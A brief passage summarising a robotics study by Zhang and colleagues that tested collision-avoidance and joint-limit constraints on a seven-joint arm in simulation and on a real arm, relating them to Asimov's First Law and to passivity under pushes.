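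Zhang and colleagues tested the constraints in simulation on an arm with seven joints. The arm avoided hitting itself, and it avoided a stationary ball even when a force pushed it. In a separate test, a real arm kept its joints within range and avoided hitting itself while a person pushed it. That test did not include the constraint against hitting other things, which matters most for the First Law.

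Zhang and colleagues treat passivity as a desirable way for a robot to respond to a push, not as an alternative to the Three Laws, and they give it up when it conflicts with the constraints.
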